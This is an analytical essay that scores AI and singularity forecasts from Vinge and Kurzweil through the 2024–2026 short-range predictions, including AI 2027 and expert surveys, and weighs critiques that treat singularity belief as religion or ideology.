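Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, is open for another four years. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005, but that part of the forecast was easy to get right. A 25-year window that began 12 years after he wrote expresses uncertainty more honestly than a single date. AI now surpasses people at many tasks, so someone scoring him in 2030 will need to decide how much of human intelligence a machine has to exceed.

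Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. It took 19 years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was more accurate. He argued in 1965 that AI's early successes would not extend to harder problems, and he was largely right about the methods of the time. But his argument was less convincing when applied to other methods, and it gave no date by which they might succeed.

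### Do forecasters put AI within their own lifetimes?

Critics often suspect that futurists choose dates that let them live to see the event. The writer Kevin Kelly called this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT, who had noticed that colleagues hoping to upload their minds expected the technology to arrive just in time for them.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They compared each forecaster's estimated remaining life expectancy with the number of years until the predicted date. If the law were true, many predictions would fall shortly before the forecaster's expected death, but they found no such cluster. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to interest people but distant enough that few will check whether it came true.

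AI Impacts later cleaned up the database and found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the number of years they expected AI to take. Wishful thinking of this kind should make older people give shorter forecasts, so the weak correlation also counts against the law.

AI Impacts also found a serious mistake in the original analysis. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but the spreadsheet column they used to identify experts recorded what kind of argument each prediction rested on. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. People who cite the paper as proof that experts know no more about AI timelines than anyone else are relying on that comparison. The error does not affect the lifetime test, which does not use the column.

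The test is biased because the database includes only people who published a date, and someone who expects AI in 300 years has little reason to write about it. A young forecaster who says "20 years" will also put AI within their own lifetime, even without wishful thinking. The test is therefore better evidence against wishful thinking among forecasters as a group than in any one of them. Vinge's window closes in 2030, when he would have been 85, but he died in 2024. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, so he will probably live to see his date only if he is at least partly right about longevity.

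## Scoring the short-range AI forecasts of 2024 to 2026

Many AI forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 gave dates only a year or two away, so both those who now predict superintelligence and those who dismiss it already have a track record that can be checked.

### Benjamin Todd's scoring of October 2026

The fullest comparison so far is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd. It covers 18 months of progress and scores forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the general public, AI experts, AI company leaders and Todd himself. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025. The panel's AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters answer new questions every month, according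 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
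| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

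Todd forecast higher scores on the two benchmarks than most people did, so the typical panel member missed by more than he did. He did better on the time horizon, which he predicted would reach six hours by the end of the year. Only his revenue forecast may have been too optimistic, with a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a constant number of percentage points, when low scores tend to grow by a constant factor. Going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so someone who expects another two-point gain will predict 12% instead of 20%.

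Todd rates company leaders rather too highly in this comparison. He says that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. But a six-month prediction that comes true after 18 months took three times as long as forecast. It is also hard to rank the leaders and the panel members on the same scale, because the leaders mostly made loose public statements while the panel members gave numbers. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own, although he is frank about his misses.

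### The maths problem that AI was supposed to solve in 2054

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable in standing to the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054.

In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

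The researchers' median forecast was therefore about 30 years for something that seems to have taken 21 months. The result doesn't strictly refute that forecast, because a median of 2054 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. Other forecasters also gave low probabilities. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, and LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance by 2027 to the easier claim that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the squared errors of these two forecasts are 0.86 and 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

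Todd had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to come up with new ideas. Sceptics' forecasts were no more accurate. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Some experts came closer than the median. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least even odds that AI would help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about superintelligence.

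### How the choice of respondents biases a survey

LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which implies a median date at least 14 years earlier than the conference authors' 2054. The LEAP question was easier, the panel answered it about a year later, after a lot of progress, and the panel was made up of different people. It is hard to separate the effects of these three differences.

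Who answers a survey can bias its forecasts toward early dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists, since optimism about the field is a reason to work in it. People who think often about superintelligence may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

The choice of forecasters can make predicted dates too late. Many conference authors work on narrow problems and have never used the unreleased models inside AI companies, while the people who build those models may publish less. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions, where it is often right to predict little change. That habit would lead them to underestimate progress in a field where a benchmark score can more than double in a year.

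Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and checked whether some groups had been more willing to take part than others. That check can't correct for any bias from surveying conference authors.

The wording mattered even more in that survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people reacted to the wording.

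Even a careful organisation can misreport what its respondents said. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented a LEAP result as a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. But the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that this scenario best matched reality. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed out the difference.

Expert surveys haven't always predicted AI progress too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers with events up to early 2023 and judged the forecasts for its 32 milestones "just right" overall. An analysis published by the funder Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A reader who moves every expert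 forecast earlier because of what happened in 2026 could therefore overcorrect.

### Epoch AI's check of forecasts for 2025

A group that expected fast progress predicted benchmark results much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened.

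| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
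| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the starting values jumped when OpenAI announced its o3 model, just as the survey was going out. The survey's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than Todd's, even though Todd answered eight months later about a date a year further off.

Most of these forecasters came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They were fairly junior, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were too low on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and nearly exact on the other two, although such a group might be expected to overshoot.

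The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which the company did. But it overestimated public concern, perhaps because people who think about AI all day assume that everyone else will soon worry about it too.

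### AI 2027 and its method

The best-known short-range forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story published in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain might automate its own research and build superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the events up to mid-2025, asked what would plausibly follow, wrote the next period, and repeated this until they reached the end. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on trend extrapolations, war games and expert comments, and wrote two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which it slows down.

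The title *AI 2027* has caused a lot of confusion because 2027 was the team's most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were later. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timelines, had a median of 2032 for an AI better than the best engineer at an AGI company.

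A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so the AI Futures Project grades it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that, averaged across categories, events moved at about 65% of the story's speed. For example, the story had the leading company's valuation reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

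| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI agents impressive but unreliable, with little everyday use | Broadly correct |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

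The 65% depends on the method of averaging. When the team averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. The team's original graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in that graph and 104% of the pace in the corrected one.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the average hid the most important failure. By the team's estimate, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only 17% of the prediction. An intelligence explosion depends much more on that speed-up than on valuations or data centres. The team replied that part of the shortfall arose because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story.

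In August the team revised its estimate of reality's pace to 70–90% of the story's. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also changed the list of predictions they were grading. They removed the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the poor one for SWE-bench, and some older forecasts about computing power. The two grades are therefore not directly comparable, and some of the improvement may come from the new list. They also reported that China had not merged its AI projects as the story predicted, and that their biggest quantitative error was in the forecast of public concern about AI.

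Revenue, by contrast, was higher than predicted. AI 2027 projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

Loose comparisons can also make the story look better. In one passage, the company sidelines staff who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this with the Pentagon's decision in 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Both involve politics and safety, but nobody who read the passage in 2025 would have predicted the Pentagon's decision. FutureSearch admits that grading a story this way is hard.

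The choice of measure is also disputed. Naam compared the story's time horizons with the length of tasks that AI handles in real work at OpenAI and Google, and found the horizons too high by factors of 111 and 114 at 80% success. This doesn't make the team's grading wrong, because the story's horizons refer to benchmark tasks.

### Every revision of the dates

The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions.

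| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | 2027, for a harder milestone | 2027, for a harder milestone |

The milestones differ. Kokotajlo's first date was for the intelligence explosion, and Lifland's was for a superhuman coder. The next three rows are for the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's programmers, and the last row is for an AI that can replace its researchers too.

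The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 because it built better models and progress seemed slightly slower than expected. In April 2026 it moved them earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The team also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was near. FutureSearch moved its date only from 2032 to 2031.

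By August the team was less sure that any particular time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, so it added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second forecast is easy to reproduce. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

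The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. If it is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study whose estimates were probably too low, the date becomes May 2029. If it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date becomes September 2027.

The November revision was the largest. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's researchers before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expect this in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods put the median date for the researcher milestone between February 2027 and mid-2028. The group cites METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest reason for the change. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted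 had several plausible interpretations, so the new dates rest partly on material that even insiders find ambiguous.

Changing a forecast is fine in itself, and a forecaster who never changed the date, or only ever moved it later, would be more suspicious. But the headline dates look more precise than they are. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a two-year shift in his median was small compared with his uncertainty. Kokotajlo's range ended in April 2030, which makes his forecast much easier to prove wrong.

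### Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of 2026

AI 2027 has attracted attention partly because of "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

He was right about several things that few people were discussing in 2021. He expected companies to spend over $100 million on training a model, chatbots to earn large revenues by 2023, and models to improve their answers by writing notes to themselves. He also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer in organised groups, which he called "bureaucracies". This is close to how AI agents work now. He foresaw American restrictions on chip sales to China, but expected them in 2024 rather than 2022, when they came.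 He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and the actual number is higher. He also said AI would not yet have raised GDP.

His worst miss was the political forecast that AI propaganda would become so effective that Americans would split into separate internets according to their beliefs. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, and he thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, maths and web research instead.

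Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo accepted this for chip factories but called the general claim a myth, pointing out that he had not predicted robots everywhere. He also conceded that many of his predictions weren't quantitative enough to score. Even so, the essay is impressive evidence of his judgment about software. The evidence would be stronger if someone had collected all the detailed AI scenarios written in 2021, because people remember the one that came true.

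### Forecasts that ran too fast

Company leaders and their admirers have missed more deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. Only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. Three of the four misses were predictions for 2025: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, is much older.

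Five predictions are too few for a success rate to mean much, and the site deliberately picks the loudest. Some misses were also much closer than others. At Amodei's own company, AI's share of approved code had passed 80% by May 2026, so his prediction seems to have been about a year early. Musk's prediction was further off. Altman's depends on what counts as joining the workforce. AI 2027 had also predicted that AI would work "more like employees" in 2025, and the AI Futures Project graded that passage as fairly accurate because programmers were handing whole tasks to coding agents by then.

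Leaders also have commercial reasons to sound confident, so a reader can allow for some delay without dismissing what they say. Todd's rule of multiplying their timelines by one to three is a reasonable start for predictions about software a few months away. Nobody has tested it on predictions about superintelligence or about anything that takes years.

### Small effects on GDP and jobs

Forecasters of all kinds were mostly right to expect little change in the overall economy. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other people predicted. Rapid progress on benchmarks is compatible with small economic effects. If AI helps with 5.7% of work tasks and cuts the time they take by a quarter, it saves about 1.4% of working time. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July is about a third of one per cent of American GDP.

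These figures count against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026. They are much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because national statistics would be slow to show one. However, these companies' revenue is growing so fast that anyone who forecasts continued small effects will need to explain why most of the economy can't use their products.

### What success over 18 months can't establish

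The forecasters who expected the most from AI were usually the most accurate about 2025 and 2026. But most of their successes came from the faster trend of 2024 continuing. FrontierMath scores, programming scores and revenue all rose with it, so being right about all three is closer to one success than to three. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will score well in a fast period, whether or not they understand what drives it.

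The measures used to score these forecasts are also reaching their limits. FrontierMath has little room left to show progress above 94%. By March, Cotra had raised her forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to a guess of over 100 hours. Measurements using METR's current tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, so it may never be possible to score that guess.

Epoch AI's survey contains the most direct evidence on whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. Forecasters who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Epoch AI also notes that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they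 differ on how much benchmarks matter. A good record on FrontierMath is therefore a reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast, but only a slight reason to trust their date for superintelligence. It is hardly any evidence about Kurzweil's 2045, which is 19 years away and depends on brains and medicine as well as software.

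## Judging the charge of ideology

Critics who call singularity forecasts ideological may mean that the forecasts are religion in technical language, that they continue the politics of eugenics, or that they present a choice as inevitable. Each charge needs its own evidence. Proving any of them would not change the price of a chip or the value of r, so we learn more from them about how people hold a forecast than about whether it will come true.

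### Apocalypse without a God

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, offers the best-known religious reading. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he traces the belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds to "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". According to Geraci and Robinson, the popular science of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec borrows its structure from texts such as Revelation and 4 Ezra.

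Geraci finds four features in such texts: a struggle between good and evil divides the world, believers feel alienated from that world, a new world will end the struggle, and the people who live there will have purified bodies. Kurzweil's books roughly match all four. He contrasts intelligence with "dumb" matter and regards death as a tragedy that engineers should fix. In his new world, intelligence spreads until "the universe wakes up", and people live on as software.

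*Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the science writer Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), describes Kurzweil's plan to resurrect his father, who died in 1970. An AI would recreate him from 50 boxes of his papers, DNA from his grave and the memories of people who knew him.

In 2021 the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn proposed a more specific predecessor, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who expected human minds to converge on an "Omega Point". Fisher and Severini credit her with showing strong similarities, and possibly a direct historical link, between his ideas and those of believers in the singularity. Teilhard's work could plausibly have influenced them through his friend Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

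Some religious writers resist the comparison with religion. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agrees that the singularity is compatible with religious views but denies that it is a religion. Geraci and Robinson cite the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who thinks digital technology may offer some of what religions promise, but that its advocates are at odds with most of what Christianity means by transcendence.

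The singularity's resemblance to religion and Marxism is weak evidence of borrowing, because many stories about a great change for the better follow the same pattern. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, finds that the singularity mirrors classical Marxism's march toward a final utopia, and also treats it as a projection of late capitalism. Believers noticed the religious parallel themselves. In 1986 Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 coincided with evidence for a singularity. Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when a film-maker asked him whether God exists.

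The religious reading also fits some of Kurzweil's claims much better than others. The historian Michael Bess objects that visions of cosmic purpose are "neither verifiable nor falsifiable" (Bess, in *Appendix L*). He is right about Kurzweil's claim that the universe will wake up, but the forecast of AGI by 2029 can turn out to be false. The novelist Cory Doctorow could not tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one (Doctorow, in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*). His confusion is reasonable, since Kurzweil makes both kinds of claim in the same books.

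### The argument that belief in the singularity is faith

The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord goes further than pointing out a resemblance. He argues that belief in the singularity is fideism, which means believing something with little or no evidence, or even against the evidence. A short version appeared in Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. The full version, with Paul Bello as third author, is a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). It runs roughly as follows:

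1. The singularity is weighty, unseen and distant in time, like the miracles in the Christian creeds.
2. People can believe in such an event on only three bases: a valid argument whose premises are each at least probable, direct perception, or faith.
3. The main argument for the singularity is the one from Good and Chalmers: there will be human-level AI, it will produce AI+, and AI+ will produce AI++.
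4. These premises are neither certain nor beyond reasonable doubt, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can.
5. They are not even probable, because machines perform so badly and nobody has explained what would make AI+ more intelligent than a person.
6. Nobody has perceived anything that supports the premises either, so the belief rests on faith.

The second step sets a strange standard for forecasts. No one can perceive a future event, so every forecast has to qualify through argument, and the step requires each premise of that argument to be probable. If each of the three premises has a 51% chance, given the ones before it, each premise would pass, but the conclusion would have only a 13% chance. For the conclusion to be more likely than not, each premise needs a chance of about 80%. Someone who gives the first premise a 40% chance and the singularity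 10% would fail the test, even though that view is sensible.

In the fourth step, Bringsjord and his co-authors show that a mind more powerful than any ordinary computer involves no contradiction. This proves that human-level AI isn't logically certain, but hardly anyone had claimed it was. It doesn't create a reasonable doubt, since juries convict people whose innocence is logically possible. In a reply that follows the chapter, the futurist Michael Anissimov says most cognitive scientists think an ordinary computer could reproduce intelligence.

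The fifth step depends on facts about machines, and most of those facts have changed.

| Claim in 2012 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language | Judges in five-minute Turing tests picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time |
| No machine can turn the definition of a simple function into a program, as beginners do | AI wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic by May |
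| Machines show "paralysis" on problems that ought to suit them | AI has proved famous theorems |
| Nobody has explained how AI+ would differ from a person | Still disputed |

Vinge, who also replied to the chapter, thought the programming task sounded feasible with the computers of 2012. Bringsjord and colleagues had offered these failures as things anyone could perceive. By that standard, what people can perceive now supports the first premise, though it is much weaker evidence on whether AI+ would produce AI++.

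Their remaining objection is harder to meet, mainly because they ask believers to name functions that AI+ could compute and people could not. Any ordinary computer can compute whatever any other can, given enough time and memory, so no improvement in software could satisfy this demand. A patient clerk with pencil and paper can also carry out any algorithm, so by the same standard the clerk would be as intelligent as a great mathematician.

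Vinge's answer was a machine that passes a demanding Turing test and then runs much faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". Bringsjord and his co-authors do not count speed as intelligence. This disagreement hardly matters for a forecast of an intelligence explosion, because a machine that did a year of research in a day would have the same effect on the pace of progress whether or not it was called more intelligent.

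The 2011 abstract concluded that belief in the singularity should not be taken seriously in science. The 2012 chapter was more cautious, concluding that believers are fideists, people who rely on faith, but that this "in no way implies" that the singularity won't happen. Vinge accepted part of the charge. He thought some of the people building new technology probably did act on faith, and that without them there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

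### TESCREAL and eugenics

The best-known political version of the charge comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page, and published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The letters stand for seven movements:

- Transhumanism, which aims to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.
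- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that a singularity is coming and that people should help it go well.
- Cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through space and merging with machines.
- Rationalism, here meaning the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.
- Effective altruism, which tries to do the most good per dollar or hour.
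- Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They infer that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among the people building it. They say the resulting AI harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while its makers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Instead of AGI, they recommend building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test.

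Some of the history is accurate. Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people could have more children, among the dangers to humanity. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email about intelligence that he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s.

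Becker documents connections among three of the movements. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and many people first encountered transhumanism through their mailing list. Bostrom was active on the list before he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Kurzweil quoted More's "Principles of Extropy" in *The Singularity Is Near*.

The inference from this history to present attitudes needs more support. A link between founders isn't evidence of what engineers believe today, and biased AI can arise without any interest in AGI. Gebru's own 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, and found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men. These were narrow products, so an ideology of AGI can't easily explain the bias. But the study also supports Gebru and Torres's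 recommendation, since the researchers could measure the bias only because the task was so well defined.

Other critics object to the grouping itself. In 2023 Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a transhumanist institute, called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. Ozy Brennan objected in *Asterisk* in 2024 that it treats movements that quarrel with each other as one. Their complaint is partly justified, since Yudkowsky, who belongs in at least two of the categories, wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and many effective altruists mainly give money for malaria nets.

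Gebru and Torres could reply that those racing to build AGI and those who want to ban it both assume it will decide humanity's future. That is a fair description of the debate, but it makes the theory hard to test, because building AGI and opposing it would both count as evidence for the bundle. A note in Globaia's summary of the paper gives a narrower reading, in which the claim is about the ideologies driving the race, and many people who work on AI are unaware of them.

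If the narrower claim is right, companies with little connection to these movements should be less interested in AGI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, also says it is pursuing AGI. It may be copying its American rivals, so this is only modest evidence against the claim. Companies everywhere also have commercial motives for pursuing AGI.

The paper is about whether people should build AGI and why they want to. It doesn't estimate when AGI will arrive or how hard it is to build, so readers are wrong to cite it as proof that AGI isn't coming.

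### When forecasters call a choice destiny

Becker objects mainly to the word "will". Kurzweil writes that people will have nanotechnology and will fill the universe with intelligence, when he could say that they may or could choose to. Becker thinks this wording appeals to technologists because it makes the future look predictable and relieves them of responsibility for what they build. He points out that even Moore's law was a decision, because chip executives had to keep paying for it.

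His best example is the top speed of human travel. For thousands of years it was about 35 miles per hour, on a horse. Trains, cars, aircraft and rockets then raised it roughly exponentially, with each technology taking over from the last, as Kurzweil says computing technologies do. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour, and no one has gone faster since. Going much faster would have cost too much, and no new technology made it cheap. The example shows that a series of successful technologies doesn't guarantee another, though it doesn't show that computing will stop improving too.

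Becker is less reliable as a forecaster than as a critic of Kurzweil. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long slump in progress, might be "just around the corner", and the zoologist Matthew Cobb, who expects the singularity to remain science fiction for decades or centuries. No winter has come, and AI now does a growing share of AI research. Much of Becker's case against AGI concerns how hard it would be to copy a brain, which AI companies have not needed to do.

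Fisher and Severini find untested beliefs about history on both sides. Sceptics, like believers, come in strong and weak forms. Weak sceptics such as Modis accept long-range forecasting but assume a different curve. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-range forecasts. Fisher and Severini's examples include the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

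They argue that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, at least implicitly, and that science can't prove the answers:

- Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and could they tell if they had?
- Over what period does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation outrun the bottlenecks that hold it back, keep pace with them, or fall behind?

This list is useful, but evidence bears on all three questions more than Fisher and Severini allow. The first question combines whether a machine can understand anything with whether it can do a scientist's work. People can check whether it can do the work, but no test of performance could refute the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer running a program would not truly understand anything, however well it behaved. Forecasters' records help with the second question, since Kurzweil's ten-year predictions did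 much better than his twenty-year ones. The third is close to the question of whether r is above, equal to or below 1, and economists are already trying to estimate r.

Fisher and Severini quote Acemoglu's sceptical argument from 2024 that where there is no good information about the desired outcome, AI will learn by copying people and so won't do better than they do. AI has since gone beyond human mathematicians on some problems, but his claim doesn't cover those, because a computer can check the outcome in mathematics. He could still be right about management or design. Because he stated the condition, readers can tell which evidence counts for or against his claim.

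Forecasters can defend the word "inevitable" with Vinge's argument that if superhuman AI would give a large enough competitive advantage, somebody will build it whatever the others decide. This argument doesn't depend on cosmic destiny. One counterexample is human cloning, which no one is known to have done in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep, though it is weakened by the fact that a cloned person would give a country no military or economic advantage. Vinge's argument supports "likely unless governments cooperate", which is a much weaker claim than "inevitable".

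### The genetic fallacy and its limits

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some colleagues disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Physicists accepted the Big Bang after they found radiation left over from it, and Lemaître's religion was irrelevant to whether the theory was true. The same reasoning applies to the link to eugenics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of regression, which gives correct results regardless of his views.

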